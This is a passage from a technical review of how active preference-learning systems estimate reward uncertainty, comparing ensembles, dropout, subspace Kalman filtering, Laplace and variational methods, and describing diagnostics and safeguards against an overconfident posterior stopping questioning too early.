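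Dropout has the opposite weakness. Suppose it switches off each feature with probability ρ and scales up the remaining ones to compensate. If both options get the same mask, the variance of the reward difference is

ρ/(1 − ρ) · (w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …)

where w now stands for the fitted weights. The number of answers does not appear in this formula, so the uncertainty need not shrink as the learner asks more. A feature with a fitted weight of zero contributes nothing, even if its weight is zero only because the learner has never asked about it.

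*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compared the two methods on simulated control tasks. The learner asked for preferences between pairs of recorded motions, fitted a reward model to the answers and trained a policy on that reward. On many popular benchmarks, a constant reward produced about as good a policy as the true reward, so the paper focused on five tasks where it did not. The scores in the next table are averages over three runs, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

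| Task | Random questions | Ensemble EIG | Dropout EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 89 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 71 | 44 |
| Running robot | 96 | 101 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 92 | 84 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 80 | 159 | 65 |

Questions chosen using the ensemble did better than random questions on three tasks, while those chosen using dropout did better on none. A simpler rule, which picks the question that splits the ensemble's members most evenly, beat random questions on four tasks. Scores well above 100 mean that a learned reward produced a better policy than the true reward did, so policy performance is a noisy measure of how well the learned reward matches the person's preferences.

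### A Gaussian filter in a subspace

A network may need far fewer adjustable directions than it has parameters. Yutai Zhou and Erdem Bıyık use this idea in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, where they write the network's parameters as

θ = Az + θ*

Here θ* is a fixed set of trained weights, A is a fixed matrix and z is a list of 200 numbers. The learner keeps a Gaussian over z with a full covariance matrix. The procedure is as follows:

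1. Train the network on eight warm-up comparisons for 420 steps, and save 200 of the weight vectors along the way. The final weights become θ*.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions among the saved vectors. These directions form A.
3. Start with a Gaussian over z that has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.07 in each direction.
4. Draw 100 values of z, turn each into a full network, and ask the question with the highest EIG.
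5. Approximate the predicted answer probability by a straight line in z, update the Gaussian with the Kalman filter equations, and return to step 4.

The networks had 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, for a total of 5,377 parameters, and the posterior has no variance in 5,177 directions. The warm-up comparisons also influence which directions have variance. In a linear model, training on eight questions moves the weights only along those eight query directions, so the saved vectors contain no information about any others. A neural network's gradients change during training, so its path covers more directions, but the same eight questions still determine that path.

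A random subspace avoids this dependence. If all 5,377 parameters have the same prior variance, 200 random directions preserve on average about 3.7% of the prior variance of any reward difference. A wider prior can compensate for a loss that is about the same for every question. On one walking-robot task, Zhou and Bıyık found that random directions did worse than trained ones in small subspaces but matched or beat them as the dimension increased.

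The filter's noise setting can also make the posterior too narrow. An answer with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a predicted tie. The Kalman filter assumes Gaussian noise, and Zhou and Bıyık fix its variance at 0.07. They intend this value to prevent large updates towards overconfident predictions, but it makes updates larger near a tie. If the reward difference has a variance of 1, the curvature of the logistic model at a tie would reduce it to 0.80, but the filter reduces it to 0.53. If the two answer probabilities enter as separate measurements, as the paper's equations describe, the variance falls to 0.36. Before each update, the filter adds 0.0001 to the variance in every direction, which keeps the distribution from collapsing completely.

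Zhou and Bıyık tuned these noise levels and report that performance is sensitive to all of them. The posterior's width therefore depends partly on tuned constants, as it did in AVRIL, the variational method that stopped improving after ten queries.

### How the subspace filter compares

Zhou and Bıyık tested the filter on 12 simulated control tasks, with 12 runs per task. Each learner chose 60 questions from a pool of 150,000, and simulated users gave the wrong answer about 5–15% of the time. The baselines were an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and MCMC over the last layer only. The score summarises how well the model predicted held-out answers over the whole session. The second column of the table shows how much each method improved on the same method with randomly chosen questions.

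| Method | Gain from choosing questions by EIG | p-value of the gain | Score relative to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace filter | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | < 0.001 | −0.01 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 | −0.05 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | −0.21 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.25 |

The filter scored highest, but choosing its questions barely improved its score. By these figures, it still scored about 0.04 higher with random questions than the ensemble did with chosen ones, so most of its advantage must come from how it learns from answers and from where it starts. Zhou and Bıyık observed that the filter often predicted much better than the baselines before the first chosen question, and they suspect that the baselines overfitted the warm-up comparisons.

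The ensemble gained most from active choice, which fits the linear analysis, since its members disagree most where no questions have been asked. But this gain does not show that its posterior was wide enough, because halving the EIG of every question would not change which 60 questions were chosen.

The filter stayed ahead when every method used five posterior samples, so the number of samples does not explain its lead. In a separate test with three runs, increasing the ensemble from five members to 100 raised its final log-likelihood per answer from −0.52 to −0.31, while the filter scored −0.22 and −0.26. The filter was also much faster because it processes each answer once. A session with the filter took 12 minutes, compared with about an hour for the ensemble, six hours for Laplace and 13 hours for last-layer MCMC.

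Zhou and Bıyık measured calibration by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap, across bins of predictions, between the predicted probability and how often the prediction was right. On a walking-robot task with three runs, the filter had the lowest calibration error of the five methods. It came second to the ensemble with chosen questions on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Across all 12 tasks, the filter and last-layer MCMC appeared best calibrated.

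As in the earlier one-answer example, good predictions of answers are weak evidence that the uncertainty about the reward is right. Policies trained on the five methods' rewards also performed about equally well, so the advantage in prediction did not lead to better behaviour.

### Last-layer Laplace with duelling Thompson sampling

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model on people's comparisons and then trains another model to earn a high reward. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) added a last-layer Laplace approximation to this process. They point out that the original version of RLHF chose comparisons by ensemble disagreement, which worsened performance on some tasks.

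Their method uses duelling Thompson sampling instead of EIG. It draws a reward function from the approximate posterior and takes the candidate with the highest sampled reward as one side of the comparison. A mixing weight α determines how it picks the rival. At α = 1, it favours candidates with high predicted scores, and at α = 0, it picks the one whose probability of losing to the first candidate is most uncertain.

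In the first experiment, the learner searched for the lowest point of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a narrow curved valley. The comparison method was preferential Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process, which also used a Laplace approximation. In two dimensions, the neural method ended with a 44% lower error on average over five runs, but the Gaussian process had completed only about 850 questions by the ten-hour limit. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 questions, while the neural method used all 4,000. These results show that a last-layer approximation scales better. They are weak evidence about its accuracy, because the two methods used different models and different numbers of questions.

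The second experiment used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and replaced human annotators with another reward model. The baseline compared two randomly chosen responses. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Selection rule | 1,400 comparisons, three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 54.9 |
| α = 0 | 59.6 | 58.7 |
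| α = 0.5 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| α = 1 | 59.3 | 63.5 |

Random selection became slightly less accurate with two and a half times as much data, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. The best setting in the longer run was α = 1, where the posterior variance does not directly affect the choice of rival. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once more data have reduced the uncertainty, but the same pattern would appear if the Laplace variances were a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

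Those variances are doubtful because the Laplace approximation covered only the roughly 512 parameters in the final layer, whereas training adjusted about 6 million. Cercola and colleagues call the resulting estimates calibrated, but they report only optimisation errors and accuracy, and do not measure calibration.

### A Gaussian over kinds of user

A learner that has data from many earlier users can confine its uncertainty to how a new user differs from them. In variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, a short list of numbers z describes the user. One network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's answers and returns a Gaussian q(z). Another network computes the reward of an option for a given z. Training maximises

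average over q of ln P(answers | z) − β · KL(q(z)‖p(z))

where p(z) is the distribution of z before any answers and β is a weight. With β = 1, this is the evidence lower bound.

Although q is a single Gaussian over z, it can represent several peaks in reward space, because the reward network can map different regions of z to very different rewards. In the earlier example of a robot whose users either like or dislike fast motions, q could cover both groups before the first answer. The learner would then assign value to asking whether the user likes speed. However, the learner treats the reward network as known, so it cannot represent a new user whose preferences fit no value of z.

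Poddar and colleagues sample many sets of two to eight questions. For each set, they run the encoder on every possible combination of answers and estimate how much information the answers would give about z. They then ask every new user the questions from the set with the highest estimate. Because they choose the questions before the user has answered anything, overconfidence after an early answer can't cut the questioning short, but the learner also can't follow up on a surprising answer.

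The score treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. If two questions test whether the user likes speed, a contradictory pair of answers counts as much as a consistent one, so the score can overstate the value of redundant questions. In simulated control tasks, choosing questions by this score still matched the policy performance of random selection with about half as many questions.

Poddar and colleagues tested active selection only in those control tasks. Their language-model experiments used randomly sampled answers to identify each user. On one dataset, half the simulated users valued helpfulness and half honesty, and the test included only comparisons where the two groups disagreed. A reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 75% of the answers correctly with the user variable and 50% without it.

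The width of q may be unreliable in that experiment because β was zero. The objective then rewards only fit to the answers, and q can fit them well by putting all its probability on the best-fitting z. Such a q can identify the user accurately, but a learner can't use it to decide whether another question is worthwhile.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

For language models, the most uncertain comparison often makes poor training data. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 language models responded to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two responses for a language-model judge to compare. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model gave each response an average reward and a standard deviation.

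Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting comparisons to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model. The next table gives the improvement in benchmark scores over the starting model. They treat differences as significant if they are at least 0.008 for fine-tuned models and 0.02 for reward models.

| Rule for choosing two responses | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
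|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that are each best in a posterior draw | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best and worst in posterior draws | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |

Choosing the most uncertain preference was clearly worse than random for fine-tuning, and its lead over random for reward modelling was just below the threshold. The rules that favoured pairs with a large gap in quality did much better, including the last one, which uses no uncertainty estimate but requires the judge to score all 30 responses. Melikidze and colleagues explain that pairing a strong response with a weak one gives a less noisy training signal than pairing two similar ones.

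These results are not evidence that the ensemble was overconfident, because even a perfect posterior could select close comparisons that are informative about the reward but less useful for fine-tuning. The uncertainty rule also differs from EIG because it adds up the uncertainty of the two responses, whereas EIG depends on the uncertainty of their difference. If ensemble members disagree about how good both responses are but agree on the gap between them, the rule gives a high score to a question whose answer would give the learner no information about the reward.

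Double Thompson sampling, the third rule in the table, did worse than random selection on both measures, although Cercola and colleagues beat random selection with a variant of it. They used a much smaller model and far fewer comparisons, and their variant often chose a different kind of rival, so the two results need not conflict. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) is more theoretical. It gives a guarantee on how many labels a learner needs for a particular problem, and it presents a greedy rule based on uncertainty.

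### Holding the model and the questions fixed

None of these studies changes only the approximation while keeping the network and the questions the same. The learners given random questions in Zhou and Bıyık's experiments come fairly close, since they shared an architecture and did not choose their own data. But each method also fitted the network differently, so average predictions differed between methods along with uncertainty.

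For language models, *RewardUQ* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison of posterior approximations. It trains four kinds of reward model on the same fixed sets of comparisons: an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model, an ensemble that adapts all layers, dropout, and a Laplace approximation over a linear last layer. Because the data are fixed, a poor posterior cannot affect which questions are asked. However, the four methods train different parts of the network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the approximation.

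The last-layer Laplace approximation ranked highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that relied on frozen features did much better with a language model already trained to judge responses, as one would expect if fixed features are their main weakness. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), dropout and ensembles were also inconsistent at identifying reliable predictions across three preference datasets. In robotics, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that the uncertainty of just two separately trained networks tracked task success much better than a last-layer Laplace approximation that ignored correlations.

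The Laplace approximation in *RewardUQ* gives a narrower posterior than the standard one. To save computation, it assigns every answer a curvature of 1, although the curvature under the logistic model is never more than 1/4. In directions with many answers, the variance is therefore at most about a quarter of what it should be, while in untested directions it stays at the prior variance. Scaling all the intervals by a common factor, as the study does, cannot correct the variance in both kinds of direction.

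The study's calibration test might not detect understated uncertainty. It checks whether the upper bound on a predicted preference probability falls below the observed frequency, and it discards settings that fail by too much before ranking the methods. If the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, intervals of zero width would pass, so a reward model could pass the test and still give every possible question an expected information gain of zero.

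## Ways to detect and correct an overconfident reward posterior

A learner can check its approximation by comparing it with posterior samples, computing importance weights, testing it on simulated users whose rewards are known, or asking the real user random questions and counting its wrong predictions. All of these checks can miss an error in a direction of reward space that no question has tested, where overconfidence often does the most harm. Widening the whole posterior by a constant factor can fix a stopping rule but not the choice of question. Fixing that choice requires an approximation whose width can vary by direction. Researchers have tried several better approximations on preference questions, but most safeguards against stopping too early are still inferred from statistics and bandit theory.

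### Comparison with samples on a smaller problem

The most direct check is to shrink the problem until Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can sample its posterior, as Bajgar and colleagues did with their gridworlds. For a preference learner, the check should compute the expected information gain (EIG) of every candidate question under both the approximation and the samples, using the same answers. Comparing the variance of each weight is not enough. The learner would wrongly skip any question whose EIG exceeds the threshold for asking under the samples but not under the approximation.

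Testing an approximation on a small problem can be misleading, because its main error may be different on a large one. In the earlier example with two directions, a mean-field learner had asked roughly 14 questions along one direction and none along the other. With two features, its variance along the neglected direction was 5.5 times too small. With a hundred features, that variance was only 8% too small, but the variance along the direction it had asked about was nine times too large.

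The samples can be wrong too. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) point to a funnel-shaped posterior where a standard convergence statistic failed to reveal bias in very long chains. Exact sampling avoids this risk, and it is possible when the reward is linear and the answers follow a probit model.

### Simulated users

Simulation-based calibration doesn't need a reference posterior. It relies on a property of exact inference: if a program draws weights from the prior and simulates answers from them, those weights are also a random draw from the posterior given the answers. For a preference learner, the check would run as follows:

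1. Draw a weight vector from the prior.
2. Run a whole session with a simulated user who has those weights, letting the learner choose its questions and stop as usual.
3. Draw samples from the final q and record what share of them lie below the true value of a test quantity, such as one weight, or w·x for a chosen x.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times.

The shares spread evenly between 0 and 1 if q is exact, but pile up at both ends if q is too narrow. The check still works when the learner chooses the questions, because the exact posterior depends only on the questions and answers, not on why the learner chose those questions.

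The result of a calibration test depends heavily on which quantity is tested. In the two-direction example, the mean-field fit's 90% intervals would contain the truth 97% of the time along the familiar direction, 66% for a single weight and 52% along the neglected direction. Someone who tested only familiar questions would conclude that the learner was slightly too cautious.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, found that earlier versions of simulation-based calibration could never detect a posterior equal to the prior, so a preference learner that ignored every answer would pass. They recommend adding the likelihood of the data as a test quantity. For a preference learner, this is the probability of all the answers given the reward weights.

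Averaging over the prior can also hide errors. Säilynoja and colleagues explain that opposite biases in two regions can cancel, and a bad region may be too small to affect the average. In a model with 50 groups of five observations each, the usual check revealed no problem even with many simulations, but their alternative, posterior calibration checking, did. It draws weights from the posterior given the real answers, simulates further answers, and refits to the real and simulated answers together.

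The refit must include the real answers. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) left them out in a one-parameter Gaussian model. The resulting correction wrongly narrowed a posterior that was already exact, cutting its standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61.

The simulated questions must also add enough information. Suppose a learner has the right mean but always reports a quarter of the true variance. If the simulated answers double the precision along some direction, the squared errors average 2.5 times the reported variance, which is easy to detect. If they raise the precision by only 10%, the ratio is about 1.3. If the learner picks the simulated questions and avoids a neglected direction, the check has almost no power to detect overconfidence there.

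For a linear reward, 1,000 sessions of ten questions require 10,000 small fits, which take little computation. The subspace filter from *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* takes 12 minutes a session, so 1,000 sessions would take 200 hours of computing, though they can run in parallel. The simulated users follow the learner's own model of how people answer, so the check tests the computation but not that model.

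### Importance weights

A cheaper diagnostic uses only the session's own answers. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, describe it for variational fits:

1. Draw S values of w from q.
2. Compute the ratio p̃(w)/q(w) for each, where p̃ is the prior times the probability of the answers.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the M largest ratios, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S.
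4. Report its shape parameter, k̂. Below 0.5 the fit is good, between 0.5 and 0.7 it is usable, and above 0.7 it is unreliable.

The 0.7 limit on k̂ matches the warning level in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015). With 4,000 draws, the diagnostic uses the 190 largest importance ratios. If the approximation q is too narrow, a few draws in its tails get very large ratios, and k̂ is high.

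For Gaussians, the meaning of k̂ is easy to work out. If p and q have the same mean and q is too narrow in at least one direction, the value that k̂ estimates is

k = 1 − (smallest ratio of q's variance to p's variance in any direction)

The mean-field fit in the two-direction example has k = 0.82, so the diagnostic should flag it. But a fit with a third of the true variance has k = 0.67 and counts as usable. If the true variance is 1, that fit puts the value of a tied question at 0.125 bits instead of 0.278, an underestimate large enough to stop many sessions early. The diagnostic also misses variances that are too large. With a hundred features, the mean-field fit has k = 0.08, even though it overvalues the familiar question sixfold.

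The diagnostic does not detect a missed peak because all the draws come from q. In the earlier example of users who either like or dislike fast motions, an approximation that keeps only the peak at +2 has k = 0 because the ratio p/q is almost constant near that peak and practically no draw lands near −2.

Experience with the k̂ diagnostic is mixed. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, found that poor approximations can have low k̂, and they describe the link between k̂ and approximation quality as heuristic. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) found no apparent relation between k̂ and the errors in its supernova distances. That test concerned point estimates, so it is weaker evidence against k̂ as a measure of uncertainty.

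Huggins and colleagues instead offer computable bounds on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn q into p. If this distance is at most ε, no standard deviation is off by more than ε. A cautious learner could add that margin to its standard deviation for w·x before it scores a question. With a margin of 0.2, the mean-field score in the two-direction example would rise from 0.07 bits to 0.14. This use of the bounds appears to be untested, and a loose bound would keep the learner asking for too long.

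### Random probe questions

When the learner is about to stop, it draws some probe questions at random, records its predicted probability for each answer, and then asks the questions. These probes test the approximation, the noise model and the reward model together because the real user answers them.

Suppose it is 90% sure of the answer to each of 20 probes and gets 14 right. A calibrated learner expects 18. If the probes are independent, its chance of getting 14 or fewer is

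sum over j from 0 to 14 of C(20, j) · 0.9^j · 0.1^(20−j) ≈ 0.011

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j probes out of 20. A calibrated learner would do that badly about 1% of the time, so the result is strong evidence of overconfidence. Milder overconfidence is easy to miss. A learner that is right 75% of the time when it claims 90% would still get 15 or more in 62% of such tests.

The probes are not fully independent, since one wrong weight can cause several wrong predictions. If all 20 run along the same direction and the variance of w·x is 0.25, a calibrated learner would score 14 or fewer about 7% of the time. The learner can find the right threshold by repeatedly drawing weights from q and simulating all 20 answers from each draw.

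Probes must cover directions that the questions have not tested. In the two-direction example, when the mean-field learner assigns 90% probability to its answer on a probe along the familiar direction, it is right 91% of the time, so twenty such probes would make it look well calibrated. When the probe combines one unit of the familiar direction with two of the neglected one, answers given 90% probability are right only 78% of the time.

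Probing only along the neglected direction would not help much either. The learner's mean there is still zero, so it predicts an even split whether its variance is 0.18 or 1, and the prediction is right in both cases. Many such probes would reveal the user's weight in that direction, but that one weight might happen to be small. Mixed probes over many neglected directions, or over many users, give a much stronger test.

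Twenty probes would triple the length of a ten-question session. A designer could instead ask each of several hundred users one probe and pool the results. This would check the system as a whole but not any individual user's posterior. The learner can still update on the answers after it has scored its predictions.

A test can fail either because the posterior is too narrow or because the user answers more erratically than the noise model assumes. Repeating a few questions helps to separate the two explanations. If the user's repeated answers agree as often as the noise model predicts but the probes fail, the error is in the reward. With a neural reward model, the probes should come from the raw pool of options, because learned features may give two very different options the same score.

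Zhou and Bıyık come closest to this check in preference learning. They scored predictions on 3,000 test questions per task to compare methods, using simulated users. The idea of using probes to decide when to stop questioning is inferred from general calibration testing.

### Widening the whole posterior

Simulation can also correct an overconfident posterior. Cai and colleagues simulate data from the prior, divide each error by the reported standard deviation, and multiply future standard deviations by the spread of the results. When they deliberately narrowed a Gaussian posterior by a factor of three, the method gave a correction factor of 3.08.

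Cai and colleagues also applied the method to a variational fit of a well-known model of test coaching in eight schools. It widened the posterior for the average effect by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6, although the sampled posteriors were only about twice as wide as the variational one. The extra width compensates for errors in the mean. Cai and colleagues aim to calibrate one quantity at a time and say that correcting a joint distribution in high dimensions is generally impossible.

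A constant widening factor works if the fit is too narrow by the same proportion in every direction, but the proportion varies by direction in mean-field fits. The table applies two widening factors to the two-direction example, where the true values of the familiar and neglected questions are 0.043 and 0.278 bits. The coverage columns show how often a 90% interval contains the truth.

| Variance multiplied by | Coverage, familiar direction | Coverage, neglected direction | Score of either question in bits |
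|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no widening) | 97% | 52% | 0.074 |
| 3.0 (calibrates each weight) | over 99.9% | 78% | 0.185 |
| 5.5 (calibrates the neglected direction) | over 99.9% | 90% | 0.278 |

Scaling the variances by 5.5 corrects the variance along the neglected direction but makes the variance along the familiar direction ten times too large. The two questions still tie, and if the pool includes the slightly longer familiar question from the earlier example, the learner still chooses it.

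Widening the posterior can waste more of the user's time. A learner that asks a question only if it expects to gain at least 0.05 bits asks that longer question 13 more times before it stops. If it multiplies its variances by 5.5 after every refit, it asks the question about 130 more times and still never tests the neglected direction.

### Approximations that can differ by direction

A full covariance matrix represents both variances in the example correctly. For large models, the usual compromise is a low-rank matrix, and its accuracy depends on which matrix has the low rank. Each answer adds precision along only one query direction, so a learner with a linear reward can store the prior precision plus one term per answer without losing information. For the 5,377-parameter networks that Zhou and Bıyık used, with 68 answers, this takes about 366,000 numbers, whereas a full covariance matrix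 has 14.5 million distinct entries. In a network, the query directions come from gradients, so the result is only locally accurate.

Restricting the covariance itself to a few directions has the opposite effect, because it removes all variance outside those directions. The subspace filter did this in its tests on preferences.

Bajgar and colleagues represent correlations with a network that gives each Q-value a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of coordinates. Q-values with nearby coordinates are strongly correlated, so the network does not grow with the number of pairs. They argue that correlations are essential because adding a constant to every Q-value leaves the expert's choices unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward likewise leaves preference answers unchanged, since they depend only on differences in reward. The method's intervals were accurate, but it learned from demonstrations,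 and it differs from the overconfident method it was compared with in more than the correlations.

In deep networks, correlations between parameters may matter less. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* reports that mean-field and structured covariances performed similarly on large image-classification tasks, though those tests measured only predictions.

Expectation propagation also fits a full covariance. At each step it removes the current approximation of one answer, puts back the exact answer probability, and computes the resulting mean and variance. With probit answers this step has a formula. If w·x has mean m and variance s² before the answer y, and z = y·m/√(1 + s²), then

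new mean = m + y · s² r(z)/√(1 + s²)

new variance = s² − s⁴ r(z)(z + r(z))/(1 + s²)

where r(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z) as before. For a few dozen answers and features the cost is negligible. Houlsby and colleagues used it on preference tasks with mostly good results, though it misses the posterior's skew. Jerfel and colleagues note that it minimises the forward KL divergence only locally and that convergence is not guaranteed.

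Linear-response corrections repair the covariance of a finished mean-field fit. Multiplying the posterior by exp(t·w) for a small vector t shifts its mean, and the rate of that shift at t = 0 is exactly the posterior covariance. A mean-field fit often has the right mean even though its variances are wrong, so the correction computes the covariance from how the fit's mean would shift. The result is exact for a Gaussian posterior, and in the two-direction example it would restore variances of 0.1 and 1. The learner doesn't have to refit for every t, because solving one linear system gives the variance of w·x for a given question.

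Yao and colleagues point out that the version by Giordano and colleagues (2017) assumes an unbiased mean, which a user cannot test directly. They suggest simulation-based calibration as a partial check, since a lopsided spread of shares is a sign of bias. The correction also fails if the fit has dropped a peak. For the robot whose fit includes only users who like speed, the mean shifts only within that peak, so the corrected variance is 0.25 instead of the correct 4.25. The correction appears to be untested in preference learning.

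Mixtures of Gaussians can keep several peaks. Jerfel and colleagues add one component at a time, choosing the component f and its weight γ to minimise

KL(p‖γf + (1 − γ)q_old)

They estimate this with reweighted draws from the previous mixture q_old, and prove that the error relative to the best available mixture shrinks in proportion to 1/K after K rounds. But the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the forward KL divergence. If the first component covers only the robot users near +2, about one draw in a trillion falls within a standard deviation of −2 or beyond it. The learner should therefore start a component on every known group of users. Myers and colleagues tested a mixture posterior on preference rankings, but sampled from it instead of fitting Gaussians.

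Normalising flows can represent both multiple peaks and skew, but they require training another neural network. *Bernstein Flows for Flexible Posteriors in Variational Bayes* (2022) uses k̂ to evaluate its higher-dimensional fits, and *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) uses it to find variables that need a better fit. In both cases, k̂ could be low even if the fit missed an entire peak.

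Changing the divergence helps only if q can take the right shape. In the two-direction example, a mean-field Gaussian fitted by forward KL has a variance of 0.55 in every direction. This is the same variance as in the fit widened to calibrate each weight, and the two questions tie again. Huggins and colleagues also prove that reverse KL can stay below 0.12 nats while the true variance exceeds the fitted one by an arbitrarily large factor. Their example uses a heavy-tailed posterior, which cannot arise from a Gaussian prior with probit or logistic answers.

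For neural reward models, running MCMC on the last layer removes the Gaussian assumption but leaves the earlier layers frozen. Zhou and Bıyık tested this on preferences with networks whose last layer has only about 65 parameters, and each question still took about 13 minutes, too long for a person to wait. The samples may not have been fully reliable either, since convergence takes upwards of a thousand steps per answer according to the main text, but the appendix lists 520.

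### Safeguards in the questioning loop

A learner can also keep a flawed posterior and limit the damage, for example by choosing a fixed share of its questions at random. Phan and colleagues proved that random choices restore learning in bandit problems under some approximation errors, including bounded reverse KL, but not under others. For preference learning, Houlsby and colleagues suggested choosing the first few questions at random but did not test the idea.

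How much random questions hurt depends on the learner, and in Zhou and Bıyık's experiments they hurt the ensemble far more than the subspace filter. When there are many features, random questions also give little information about each direction. Each question of unit length adds at most 0.64 to the total precision across all directions. With ten features and a prior variance of 1, halving the variance in every direction takes at least 16 random questions, which means a session of 80 if one question in five is random. In a short session, it would be better to pick the question whose direction overlaps least with those already asked. The learner can find it from its list of past questions, without using q.

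Requiring a minimum number of questions guards against a learner stopping immediately. For a linear reward with d features, fewer than d questions leave at least one direction at its prior variance. If that variance is 1, a question of unit length along that direction provides an expected 0.28 bits of information, so a learner with a stopping threshold below 0.28 bits should keep asking. The minimum should count independent query directions, because repeating one question thirty times covers only one direction. This rule follows from the linear model and seems not to have been tried with people.

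The learner could also stop asking questions only when a second posterior, built in a different way, also implies that no question is worth asking. Mean-field fits and ensembles pair well because they understate the variance in different places. In the two-direction example, the linear analysis of ensembles gives the variances below.

| Direction | Exact variance | Mean-field | Ensemble | Larger of the two |
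|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Neglected | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Scoring each question with the larger variance gives 0.074 bits for the familiar question and 0.278 for the neglected one, so the learner asks the neglected question next. Afterwards it may ask a few unnecessary questions along the familiar direction.

The second posterior can be slow to compute if the learner uses it only when it is about to stop asking questions. Last-layer MCMC would then require one wait of several minutes instead of sixty such waits. But two posteriors that share frozen features, a noise model or assumed groups of users can agree and both be wrong. Requiring agreement before stopping appears to be untested in preference learning.
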